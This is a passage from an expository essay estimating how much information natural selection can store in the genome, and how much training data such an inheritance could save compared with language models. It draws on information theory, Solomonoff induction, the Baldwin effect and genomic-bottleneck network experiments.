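Worden calls MacKay's main assumption absurd. He argues that fitness cannot be a simple sum because the parts of an organism depend on one another. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, however good the others are. He also objects that MacKay never properly defined the information his genomes were gaining.

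Both criticisms have force against MacKay's model, but the case for faster gains no longer depends on it. Hledík and colleagues proved an upper limit that allows for sex and for genes that interact. They define information by the difference selection makes. Suppose many copies of a population evolve under the same conditions, some with selection and some without. The more the two sets of outcomes differ, the more information selection has added. If it fixes *n* particular bases and leaves the rest to chance, the gain is 2*n* bits. Their limit on the average gain per generation is

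$$k \times N \times C$$

bits, where *N* is the size of the population and *C* measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. The information in an animal's traits can never exceed the information in this population-level measure, so the proof also covers the traits that Worden cares about.

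The factor *N* makes this limit far looser than the earlier ones. Kimura and Worden left out the role of chance in a finite population. Chance alone sometimes spreads a variant from one individual to the whole population. Weak selection only has to make this more likely, which takes very little variation in fitness per bit. At best, a population gains *N* bits for each unit of *C*, compared with only one bit when selection spreads a variant through the whole population in a single generation.

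For illustration, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000, *k* = 2 and *C* = 0.03. This allows 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and because changing conditions can reverse earlier gains.

Selection also has to preserve the information it has already added, since mutations keep damaging it. Early work suggested that a species could maintain only about 1/μ useful bases, where μ is the chance that a given base mutates in one generation. In people, μ is around one in 100 million, so the limit would be about 100 million bases. Rands and colleagues found that more than twice that many are under selection.

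An informal test also gave evidence against the strict limit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post in favor of the limit, reports in an addendum that a simulation of sexual reproduction did not match the claimed result. Wei Dai, a programmer, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues report the same relationship for large populations under weak selection and credit an earlier derivation to Chris Watkins.

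### What could have changed since the split from chimpanzees?

The human and chimpanzee lines separated more than six million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is about 250,000 generations. The different rates give very different totals for the whole body:

| Rate from | Bits per generation | Total bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 72,000 | 9 kilobytes |
| Worden, with four offspring per pair | 1 | 250,000 | 31 kilobytes |
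| Hledík and colleagues, with their illustrative values | 600 | 150 million | 19 MB |

The smallest total is equivalent to a few pages of text and the largest to about 30 books. Even the largest is less than 1/100,000 the size of the model's weights. The largest total is about ten times the 15 million bits needed to list the single-base changes in protected DNA, so the genome data suggest a tighter limit than the theory does.

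Worden concludes that people share about 99 percent of their brain design with other primates, and that language must depend mainly on abilities that already existed. His argument from the speed of evolution is weak if selection can work hundreds of times faster than he allows. But the modest number of changed DNA bases still supports a milder conclusion, that any inherited preparation specific to human language must either be compact or reuse machinery that chimpanzees also have.

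Over longer periods, the size of the genome may limit the total more than the speed of selection does. Worden estimates that animals with brains have gone through 100 million generations. At a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain, selection would have added 10 million bits, or about 1.25 MB. At 600 bits per generation for the whole body, it could have filled all 6 billion bits of the human genome, or 0.75 GB, in 10 million generations, and the genome could not have held any more.

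### Why do quadrillions of lives leave so little behind?

Zador writes that evolution could draw on the life experiences of "quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years". In one sense, those experiences were an enormous training set, but what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and selection responds only to how many descendants it leaves.

The number of descendants an animal leaves also depends heavily on luck. If a flood kills a deer with excellent eyesight, the genes behind that eyesight become slightly rarer. Selection can separate the effect of eyesight from the effect of luck only by averaging over many deer, so each life and death provides much less information than it would if luck played no part.

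Hledík and colleagues proved a limit on how much information evolution can add to the genome. In their illustration, a population of 10,000 adds at most 600 bits per generation, or 0.06 bits per individual. At Worden's rate of one bit per generation, the same population would add 0.0001 bits per individual, and a larger population would add no more in total.

The genome's storage capacity leads to the same conclusion without any theory of how selection works. If a quadrillion lives contributed to the human genome, which holds at most 6 billion bits, each stored bit took more than 160,000 lives on average. Counting only the protected DNA raises this to about two million. Weeding out new mutations took many of those lives, and this preserves old information without adding any. All the lives provided data for evolution, but a newborn inherits only the information that remains in the genome.

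### Can a short recipe contain a large brain?

A genome too small to list the brain's connections may still be able to hold rules that produce them. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which generates a grid of any size. A slightly richer rule might have neurons connect according to the molecules on their surfaces. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) that the wiring emerges through growth and that nobody can read it from the genes in advance.

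In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) describe the genome as a generative model of the organism. They compare it to a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data such as images into a few numbers and to rebuild similar images from them. In this comparison, evolution is the training that shapes the compressed description, and the growth of the embryo is the rebuilding. If they are right, there is probably no single gene for a particular connection between neurons, just as there is probably no single number for a nose in a compressed photograph.

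A brain with 10<sup>14</sup> connections can be highly organised at birth even if its instructions take up a few megabytes, so Zador's calculation doesn't show that a newborn's brain must be mostly random. Zador himself doesn't conclude that it must. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a trained image-recognition network into one 322 times smaller and recovered most of its skill.

But growth cannot add knowledge of the outside world. A program and its inputs fully determine its output. In information theory, the shortest description of the output is at most a fixed amount longer than the program. Six billion bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>6 billion</sup> brains, however large each brain grows. Random events in the embryo make brains differ further, but these differences carry no information about things in the outside world, such as wolves or grammar.

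The best counterexample is another rule that Zador mentions, which is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This instruction is very short, but a computer that follows it can learn a great deal about Go. This works because the rules fully determine which moves are good, so the computer can discover them by playing against itself. Few of the things a child learns can be worked out this way. For example, no amount of computation before birth could reveal the local word for water or which of the neighbours is dangerous.

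Some useful facts have short descriptions. For example, solid objects keep existing when they are out of sight. This is true everywhere and applies to almost everything a child looks at. A genome might encode such a fact in very few bits, and a growing brain could build it into millions of connections. But wiring rules do not automatically provide such knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues note that the simple rules known from development produce repeated modules, which do not explain how a spider can build a web.

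### Could there be other channels, or a larger genome?

Parents pass on more than DNA, because a fertilised egg also contains the proteins, RNA and cell machinery needed to read it. Most of this machinery is encoded by the mother's genes, so it largely repeats information already included in the genome count. The womb supplies food, hormones and muffled sounds. If a fetus learns something from hearing its mother speak, that speech belongs in the count of the child's data, because the learning happens within one lifetime.

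Culture transmits far more information than any genome could, but children receive it through their senses, so the count of a child's data already includes it.

Another objection is that genomes could have been larger. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, or about 30 GB. Zador takes this as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage, because it forces evolution to find general rules instead of details that suit only one situation. Even a human genome of that size would be 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections and about 80 times smaller than the model's weights.

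The human genome also has room to spare, since selection appears to protect less than a tenth of it, so lack of space probably isn't what limits the information it holds. Selection is needed to add each piece of information and then to maintain it despite mutation. Much knowledge would also go out of date before selection could add it, and learning can supply it more easily. This weakens the idea that a hard limit on storage constrained evolution. It doesn't support the claim that children inherit something like a pretrained model, which depends on how much information the genome does hold.

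### What fits and what does not

The genome is too small to hold as many facts as a leading language model. Even if none of its bases were needed to build the body, the model's weights would be thousands of times too large to fit. Rounding or compressing the weights further would narrow the difference, but much of a model's knowledge is separate facts, such as names, dates and the meanings of words, which no short rule can generate. Patel's reply to the objection from evolution is therefore sound with respect to stored knowledge.

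A small trained network could fit in the genome. Pythia-160m, the small language model in the earlier comparison of grammar learning, has about 160 million weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 80 MB, which is more than the 61 MB of protected DNA but much less than the whole genome. Humans could not have inherited this particular network, however, because English is far too young for selection to have encoded its vocabulary in the genome. A network of a few million weights for recognising faces or snakes would take up much less space, and selection would have had enough time to encode it.

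The code for training a neural network can take up a few kilobytes, so a learning algorithm would easily fit in even the 6 MB allotted to the brain. There is also room for a plan of the brain's regions, the timing of its growth, and a large set of drives and rewards. These estimates are consistent with Patel's suspicion that evolution found mainly the settings and loss functions, but they don't confirm it, because a few megabytes could equally hold compact knowledge about objects, space or other people. Even a small inheritance could still be important, since a single well-chosen bit may save a learner a great deal of data.

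## How much training data could so small an inheritance save?

An inherited bit can help a learner as much as a bit learned from data, since either one halves the number of possibilities left to consider. But an example often carries much less than one bit about what the learner is trying to find out, so one inherited bit can replace many examples.

### Trading bits for examples

Suppose a learner has to find out which of 2<sup>20</sup> rules (about a million) governs what it sees, and starts by treating them all as equally likely. Picking out one rule takes 20 bits. If each example gives a tenth of a bit, it makes the right rule about 7 percent more probable relative to each wrong one. Under Bayes' rule these factors multiply. After about 200 examples their product reaches 2<sup>20</sup>, and the right rule is as probable as all the others together.

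Another learner inherits 15 of the 20 bits, so it has only 32 rules to consider and reaches the same point after about 50 examples. Each learner would need about 66 more examples to be 99 percent sure, so the inheritance saves 150 examples either way. If each example gave only a thousandth of a bit, the same 15 bits would save 15,000 examples.

All this assumes that the inherited bits are right. If the true rule is not among the 32, a learner that considers only those will never find it. A more cautious learner could put 99 percent of its belief on the 32 favoured rules and spread the rest over the full million. When the inheritance is right, this caution adds almost nothing to the number of examples needed. When it is wrong, the learner needs about 266 examples, 66 more than if it had inherited nothing. Such a bias saves data on average if it is right in more than about 31 percent of lives,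 so selection could favour one that is often wrong.

### A limit for an ideal learner

Real learners do not start with a list of a million rules. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, worked out how an ideal learner could learn when the true rule might be anything a computer can calculate. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the learner considers every program that could be producing its data. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior probability, so the learner expects simple patterns without excluding complicated ones. It then revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

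We can compare this universal learner with one that has a head start by measuring their prediction errors in bits. A learner that gave probability *p* to what came next loses log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, which is one bit if *p* was 1/2 and ten bits if *p* was 1/1,024. Developers train language models to reduce the same quantity, averaged over tokens.

Now take a learner with a useful prior, and let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that predicts as it does. The universal learner already has this program among its hypotheses, with a prior probability of about 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. Whatever data arrive, it must therefore have given them at least 2<sup>−*K*</sup> times the probability that the better-prepared learner gave them. Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on the total loss, *L*:

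$$L_{\text{universal}} \le L_{\text{prepared}} + K$$

The universal learner loses at most *K* extra bits in total, plus a small constant, however long it runs. By the same arithmetic, the 15 missing bits in the earlier example, at a tenth of a bit per example, last for 150 examples.

Solomonoff published the first error bound of this kind fourteen years after the theory, according to Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The bound limited the squared difference between the learner's probabilities and the true ones. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extended such results from zeros and ones to any finite alphabet, which covers the tokens of a language model.

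### Applying the limit to the genome

Suppose the prepared learner is a newborn, and the universal learner gets the same experience from birth. *K* is then at most about 6 billion bits, because the genome can hold no more than that. If we plot each learner's loss against the amount of data it has seen, the area between the two curves can never exceed *K*. The newborn can therefore keep a large lead only briefly, though it could keep a tiny one for a very long time.

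The table gives the maximum number of tokens for which a lead of a given average size could last. The last column applies to a learner that has everything people share with chimpanzees and lacks only the single-base changes since the two lineages split.

| Average lead per token | Whole genome (6 billion bits) | Protected DNA (490 million bits) | Changes since chimpanzees (15 million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
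| 1 bit | 6 billion | 490 million | 15 million |
| 0.1 bit | 60 billion | 4.9 billion | 150 million |
| 0.01 bit | 600 billion | 49 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 0.001 bit | 6 trillion | 490 billion | 15 billion |

A lead of one bit per token is large, because it means giving the right token twice the probability on average. An ideal learner would close that gap within 6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a ten-trillion-token corpus. If a network were still that far behind after trillions of tokens, part of the cause would have to be how it learns, not just its lack of a genome.

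A lead of 0.001 bits can matter, because prediction error is an average and a skill may depend on very few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step of an argument, and a learner's prediction error is one bit higher on those tokens but no higher on the rest. Its average error is only 0.001 bits higher, yet it reasons noticeably worse. The limit would allow a difference of this kind to persist for 6 trillion tokens, so even for an ideal learner, it does not rule out that an inheritance saves trillions of tokens on some particular skill.

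The limit for the whole genome is too loose to be useful over a single childhood. Spread over 200 million words, 6 billion bits come to 30 bits per word, but a learner that gave 100,000 words equal probability every time would lose only about 17. The protected DNA allows about 2.5 bits per word, which is still a very large advantage. Only the limit for the changes since the split from chimpanzees is restrictive, at 0.075 bits per word. Even those 15 million bits could give a child a one-bit advantage on each of the first 15 million words, or about fifteen months of speech in a talkative family.

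### What a pretrained network would still lack

The comparison so far starts with a newborn child and an untrained network. A pretrained language model, by contrast, can infer from text some of the information a genome might have supplied.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, derived limits on the errors a universal learner can still make after seeing some data. Roughly, these limits depend on how many bits it takes to describe the true source of the data, given the data already seen. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a complicated picture that takes about a million bits to describe and repeats forever. The limit on total error is around a million bits, but hardly any error remains after the first showing, because all that is left to learn is that the picture repeats.

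An ideal learner that had read ten trillion tokens would similarly have worked out that dropped objects fall and that people act on what they believe. If a genome encodes such facts, inheriting them would no longer save this learner much data. It would still lack any inherited information that the text does not imply, perhaps including some of what a body needs to control its movements.

This bears on the second argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that even pretrained models need far more examples than an educated person to learn a new skill. Patel's example is a new programming language. Missing inherited facts are a poor explanation for the gap on a skill like that, since the relevant background is in the pretraining text. It is more plausible that people and networks learn differently, though people could still inherit their way of learning.

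### Why a real network could lose far more

Nobody can build Solomonoff's learner, because it would have to weigh infinitely many programs, some of which never stop running. Rathmanner and Hutter describe it as a gold standard that practical methods can only approximate. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks approximate it well. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents a mathematical argument that minimising prediction loss amounts to searching for short programs. But *LLM in-context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, says its author had seen no convincing empirical evidence that in-context learning works this way, despite having co-written a paper that claimed it does.

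The limit also ignores computation, which matters a great deal for evolution. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The finished network contains little information according to classical information theory, because its recipe is short. But following that recipe took thousands of hours on specialised chips, so having the finished network is much better than having only the recipe.

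Cryptography gives a more extreme example. A pseudorandom generator turns a short key, say 256 bits, into a long stream of zeros and ones that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. A learner that inherits the key and the generator predicts every digit. The universal learner soon catches up, because in effect it tries all 2<sup>256</sup> keys. But any learner with realistic computing power keeps losing about one bit per digit however much of the stream it sees, so no amount of data anyone could collect would replace the 256 inherited bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that such streams are almost completely unpredictable to every efficient learner, given the standard assumption that secure generators exist.

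Nature is not encrypted, and evolution could not have broken such a code either. But selection tested designs over quadrillions of lives, and some of the short recipes it found may be very hard to rediscover within one lifetime or one training run, so the *K*-bit limit does not apply to an ordinary network. An inherited learning rule that fits in a few kilobytes would be a missing ingredient that could save such a network trillions of tokens, although an ideal learner would not need it.

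*K* is uncertain too, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Rathmanner and Hutter note that changing machines alters *K* by no more than the length of a program that translates between them, but there is no agreed definition of a natural machine. The machine that runs a genome is a fertilised egg. Commenters on *On zero knowledge intelligence*, a LessWrong post, point out that a count of DNA letters leaves out the complexity of turning them into a person. That complexity may be small compared with 6 billion bits, since DNA also encodes most of the egg's machinery, but no one has measured it.

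Finally, the limit compares two learners that receive the same data, so it leaves out any benefit from inherited rewards that direct a baby towards better data.

### How many lives can teach a bias

All this leaves open how evolution could have arrived at a bias worth inheriting. A learner with only one task has no way of telling which of its lessons will apply elsewhere. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, studied learners that face many related tasks, such as recognising each of a large number of faces. The tasks differ, but the same visual features help with all of them. He showed that the number of examples needed per task, *m*, grows roughly as

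$$m \sim a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of tasks the learner has data on. The term *a* is what a task would need if the learner already had the right bias, and *b* reflects how many different biases the learner has to choose among. Every task gives evidence about the shared features, so the tasks split the cost of finding them. Each task still has to pay *a* for what is peculiar to it.

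For a neural network with *k* shared features and *W* weights that compute them, *a* is proportional to *k* and *b* to *W*. Ignoring the constants, a network with 20 features and 10,000 weights needs about 10,020 examples to learn a single task. It needs 120 examples per task if it learns 100 tasks, and 21 per task if it learns 10,000. The total rises from about 10,000 examples to 210,000, but after that a new task of the same kind needs only about 20.

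At 4 bits per weight, these features take up 5 kilobytes. An animal that inherited them would need about 10,000 fewer examples to learn its first task. A learner without them would need those extra examples only once if it kept the features for later tasks, whereas a network trained from scratch for every task needs them each time. Baxter reports that he and a colleague trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

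Evolution fits this setting well if each life counts as a task. Then *a* covers the local details that each animal has to learn for itself, and the shared bias is whatever stayed useful from life to life. With quadrillions of lives, *b*/*n* would shrink to almost nothing, and a child would need only *a*.

Baxter's numbers do not apply directly to evolution, because his learner can use every example from every task, while selection gets at most a small fraction of a bit from each life. He also does not consider computation, and he assumes the set of possible biases includes a good one. For evolution, that set consists of whatever brains mutations can produce.

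His guarantee also covers only new tasks from the same environment as the old ones, so it doesn't extend to tasks that no ancestor faced, such as driving or algebra. Even for the tasks it covers, it limits only the average error. If the learned bias allows an average error of 1 percent, up to one new task in ten could still have an error of 10 percent or more. The theory applies to pretraining as well as evolution, since pretraining on many kinds of text can also give a network shared features.

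A genome too small to store much content can therefore still save a lot of data. Five kilobytes of the right features can replace thousands of examples on a single task, and theory sets no useful upper limit on the saving for learners with limited computing power. Researchers can measure the saving directly by generating a network's starting weights from an artificial genome much smaller than the network, then testing how quickly the network learns.

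## What happens when networks are evolved or squeezed through a small genome?

Although animals do not pass on what they learn, selection can favour those that learn a useful skill easily. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that this could gradually make the skill inherited. After many generations the animals need less experience to acquire it, and some may be born with it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

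### How learning can guide evolution

Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated the effect in a computer simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can make the connection, leave it out, or install a switch that the organism sets by learning. Only one of the 2<sup>20</sup> wiring patterns (about a million) helps the organism reproduce, and all the others are equally useless. The organism learns by setting its switches at random on every trial, and it stops if it hits on the right pattern.

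Without learning, selection cannot favour partly correct genomes, because one with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none. With learning, an organism with ten correct genes and ten switches finds the pattern in about 1,000 trials on average, and one with only five switches needs about 32. Organisms that find it sooner have more offspring, so selection favours genomes with more of the correct connections built in, even though no organism passes on its switch settings. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

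In the simulation, half the genes start as switches and a quarter start in each fixed form, so about one organism in 315 begins with no wrong gene and has some chance of learning the pattern. The population found the pattern after producing far fewer than a million organisms, but never found it when evolution ran without learning. Even if an organism had been born with the pattern in that case, it would probably not have passed it on, because mating with a different partner breaks up the combination.

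Selection did not set every switch, however. An organism with only two or three left to learn finds the right settings in a handful of trials, so it gains almost nothing from having them built in. Peter Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* stresses that the effect depends on the drawbacks of learning as well as its benefits. Where learning is quick and safe, selection does little to replace it with instinct. A skill that is missing at birth may therefore still have been shaped by a long history of selection.

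Hinton and Nowlan also point out that the effect can begin only if an organism can already recognise when it has found the right pattern. That fits Marblestone's suggestion that evolution supplied rewards, since a reward is a way of recognising success.

Biologists have disputed how much the simulation proved. Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that it showed only how easily selection favours the ability to learn, which is different from making a learned behaviour innate. Earlier work by Santos and others found that learning sped up evolution under the simulation's original starting conditions, but not under some others. Hinton and Nowlan said that the effect is of little interest if evolution can already improve organisms in small steps.

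### Squeezing a trained network through a small genome

In the simulation, each connection has its own gene, which is impossible in a large brain. To get around this, Shuvaev and colleagues, a group that includes Zador, designed an algorithm that uses two neural networks. The large one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The small one, which stands in for the genome, takes labels for two neurons of the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the large network's weights.

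For the digits, each label is a string of ten zeros and ones, loosely modelled on the molecules by which growing neurons recognise one another. If a neuron receives a pixel of the image, its label gives the pixel's position. Training then alternates between the two networks:

1. The large network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task, using 10,000 images in the case of digits.
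2. The small network trains to reproduce the large network's new weights from the labels. It is too small to memorise them, so it has to find regularities.
3. The small network generates a full set of weights, which differ somewhat from the ones it was copying. The large network starts its next round of training from these.
4. The cycle repeats 500 times.

When the large network is deeper, it cannot learn from the poor weights that an untrained small network generates. It therefore keeps most of its own trained weights in the early rounds and takes a larger share from the small network as the small network improves.

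At the end, the researchers generate the large network once more and test it before it has had any training of its own. They call the result its innate performance. The table gives the results for digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and airplanes. Guessing would score 10 percent on either.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained without compression |
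|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The small network behind the 94 percent result has 1,973 weights, which would fit in one kilobyte at 4 bits each. Video games allowed much stronger compression. In the shooting game BeamRider, innate performance stayed close to that of a trained network up to about 3,500-fold compression.

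These networks start well, but they do not necessarily learn faster. On the photographs, a network that started at 76 percent improved from there just as a network trained from scratch does once it reaches 76 percent. The researchers also used the small network from the digits task to set the starting weights of a network that had to recognise clothing. That network learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights. The researchers suspect that recognising digits is too simple a task to make a network find features that are useful for other tasks.

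Moving from the photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. A network trained from scratch needed about 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, to learn the house numbers, while one that started with all nine layers of the photograph network needed about one. It made no difference whether those layers came directly from the trained network or from the much smaller genome.

The researchers then transferred only the first layer and started the others at random. With the compressed version of that layer, the network got 50 percent of the house numbers right after 3.2 epochs, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. Compression had evidently kept the useful parts of the layer and removed some of the rest. Both networks started with a transferred layer, so these figures do not show how much faster they learned than a network trained from scratch. Transferring only the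 last two layers made learning slower than a random start. Early layers of an image network usually detect edges and textures, which appear in pictures of both cats and house numbers, while the last layers are specific to the ten categories.

Compression also prevented odd movements in a simulated running task. Uncompressed networks often moved forward in unusual ways, such as gliding on their backs, but networks generated from a genome 4.9 times smaller ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks did poorly at first but adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones, whose unusual ways of moving no longer worked.

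In a control experiment on the digits, the researchers kept all the weights that the small network had generated but assigned them to connections at random. Innate performance dropped to chance, yet the network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights. It had inherited only the overall distribution of weight sizes, which a genome could specify in a few numbers.

### Selecting for what a network can learn

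Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez of Princeton put selection itself into the experiment, in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. Their method, which they call evolutionary conditioning, treats a network's starting weights as its genes:

1. Each network in a population starts with inherited weights and trains on a task by gradient descent.
2. The program scores every network after this training.
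3. It selects the best three, takes the weights they had before training, and copies these with small random changes to make the next generation. Everything the parents learned is lost.

One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. After 2,000 generations, the networks kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 time steps before any further training, compared with 6.9 for untrained networks and the maximum of 1,000 for fully trained ones. The other task was to learn facts about plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly and sing. Over 4,000 generations, the networks' error on this task stayed level or rose.

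Evolution had not improved the networks' innate performance, but it sped up their later learning. When Midler and Pan Vazquez gave the networks ordinary training on the plants and animals, those that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148 epochs to exceed 99 percent accuracy, while those that had not evolved needed 1,597. The evolved networks also learned in a different order. Networks usually learn to tell plants from animals before they separate birds from fish, but the evolved ones learned all these distinctions at once.

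The journal eLife published the paper in August 2026, unrevised and with two reviews. Its editors called the study useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked how much selection contributed to the results, and proposed comparing the networks with others that go through rounds of brief training and random changes without selection.

This concern seems serious. The networks started with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and every generation added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Such changes accumulate with the square root of their number, so without selection, 4,000 generations would produce a total change with a standard deviation of about 0.63, making a typical weight about ten times as large as at the start. Larger starting weights can speed up the training of a small network, and the shuffled digit weights also showed that weight sizes alone can matter. A control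 population that mutated without selection would show how much of the tenfold gain comes from this growth in weight size.

The other reviewer objected that the method was not new and pointed to a very similar experiment from Google DeepMind. Midler and Pan Vazquez describe earlier work, including Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation, as passing learned weights from parent to child, but the organisms in that simulation never passed on their switch settings.

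### Many tasks instead of one

That experiment, from *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018), gives better evidence because its networks had to learn something different in each life. Each task was to fit a sine wave, with its own height and position, from ten points. A network could take five steps of gradient descent, and its fitness depended on how well it then predicted other points on the wave. Each generation faced 25 new waves.

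Before any training, the evolved networks already produced a curve that looked like a sine wave, and a few training steps were enough to fit it to the target wave. They did about as well as networks prepared by MAML, a method that uses gradient descent in the outer loop to find starting weights from which new tasks are easy to learn. Both adapted faster than a network with ordinary pretraining on waves from the same family.

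This last comparison bears directly on whether evolution counts as pretraining. Pretraining used the right kind of data but trained the network to predict waves rather than to learn them quickly, and the network lacked something that selection for learning had supplied. The result may not apply to language models, because a language model can often infer its task from the preceding text. The pretrained network's input did not show which wave it had to predict, so the best it could do was predict an average.

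Fernando and colleagues also tested whether inheriting learned weights would work better. They had a simulated cheetah run forwards in some episodes and backwards in others. When training carried over from one episode and generation to the next, the networks got stuck running backwards. Networks that started every episode from inherited, unlearned weights could learn either direction. Selection raised the learning rate in these networks and pushed it to the minimum in the others. But when the task was always to run forwards and only the target speed varied, passing on learned weights worked better.

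Language is closer to the running task with two directions, since one child grows up with Finnish and another with Swahili.

### Ability or readiness to learn

The genomic bottleneck algorithm stores ability, whereas evolutionary conditioning produces a readiness to learn, because the two methods reward different things. The small network in the bottleneck algorithm learns to copy a trained network, so it acquires whatever makes that network good at its task. In evolutionary conditioning, Midler and Pan Vazquez score their networks only at the end of training, so mistakes made along the way do not lower the score, and selection does not favor better performance at birth.

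For a young animal, mistakes can be fatal. The philosopher Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, models a childhood in which every failure carries a probability ε of death. The chance of surviving *F* failures is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^F$$

If each failure carries a 1 percent risk of death, an animal that fails 100 times before it masters a skill has a 37 percent chance of growing up, while one that fails 20 times has an 82 percent chance. An animal can reduce its failures by starting out better or by improving faster, so selection in this model favours both. Shuvaev and colleagues also expect strong selection for both in nature, although their algorithm mainly produced better starting performance.

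How much an individual practises also affects how fast evolution proceeds. Fernando and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Ron Keesing and David Stork evolved the starting weights of a digit-recognising network. If every network trained for a long time, they all ended up performing well, so selection had little variation to act on. If they trained too briefly, the advantage of better starting weights barely showed in their performance. Evolution went faster when the amount of training varied at random from one network to another.

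Readiness to learn can come from the body instead of the network's weights. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), simulated creatures inherited only their bodies, and each had to learn from scratch how to control its own. The time the best creatures needed to reach a given level of performance still fell quickly over the generations in all three environments, because selection favored bodies that were easier to control.

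### How far do these results apply to brains?

The bottleneck algorithm passes learned weights to the next generation through the small network, but biology has no such channel. Hinton and Nowlan explain that one would be hard to build because, to write a learned skill into its genes, an animal would have to work backwards from a change in its brain to the genetic change that would cause the same result through growth and learning. The algorithm solves this problem with gradient descent. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic but argue that the net effect resembles ordinary evolution. Their results are good evidence that a small genome can hold a useful skill, but weaker evidence that natural selection could find such a genome.

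Evolutionary conditioning has the opposite problem. Networks don't inherit learned weights, but each one inherits all its starting weights, so there is no bottleneck.

The tasks are also tiny, and the compression is modest compared with biology's. Shuvaev and colleagues achieved at most about 3,500-fold compression, whereas the human genome is hundreds of thousands of times too small to list the brain's connections. Larger networks may allow more compression, because the labels that identify neurons lengthen slowly as neurons are added. Ten binary digits can distinguish about 1,000 neurons, and twenty about a million. But label length only sets a minimum size for the artificial genome, and a brain that does many different things may need many more rules.

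The outer loops used far more training than they saved any single network. For the digits, 500 rounds of 10,000 images come to about 83 epochs, while a network trained from scratch needs about 20. For the photographs, the total is 5,000 epochs. Evolutionary conditioning took 4,000 generations of 100 networks with 100 epochs each, or 40 million epochs, to save about 1,450. The outer loops reduce total training only if a great many learners inherit the result, as they do in a species.

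Epochs are also an imperfect measure of sample efficiency. A network that needs 148 passes through a set of facts instead of 1,597 learns faster, but it still uses every fact in the set. The experiments with plants and animals therefore did not test whether evolved networks can learn from fewer distinct examples. The sine-wave experiments come closer to testing this, since each network had only ten points to learn from.

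### Attempts to combine a small genome with selection for learning

A more realistic experiment would use a small genome, score networks on how well they learn, and discard what they have learned. *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Wong, Ooi and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this. Its networks solve physics equations, such as those for the spread of heat. The genome is a small set of numbers that defines a probability distribution, from which each network's hidden-layer weights are drawn at random. During its life a network learns only the weights of its output layer, which takes milliseconds, and selection depends on how well it performs afterwards.

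On an equation that describes how chemicals spread and react, the evolved networks were 70 times as accurate as networks prepared by a gradient-based method like MAML and took 700 times less computing time. They inherit only the distribution, so a genome evidently does not have to specify individual connections to make learning faster. However, these networks learn by checking their answers against a known equation and need no labelled examples during their lifetimes. The gains in accuracy and computing time therefore do not show how much less data a child might need with such an inheritance.

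In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a network out of identical modules for tasks that require memory, such as reporting whether the latest digit in a sequence matches one from several steps earlier. They used a small network to generate the connections between the modules and trained the remaining weights directly. This worked on tasks that reached back up to 40 steps, with far fewer trainable parameters than training every connection directly. Networks with small modules also withstood random damage better.

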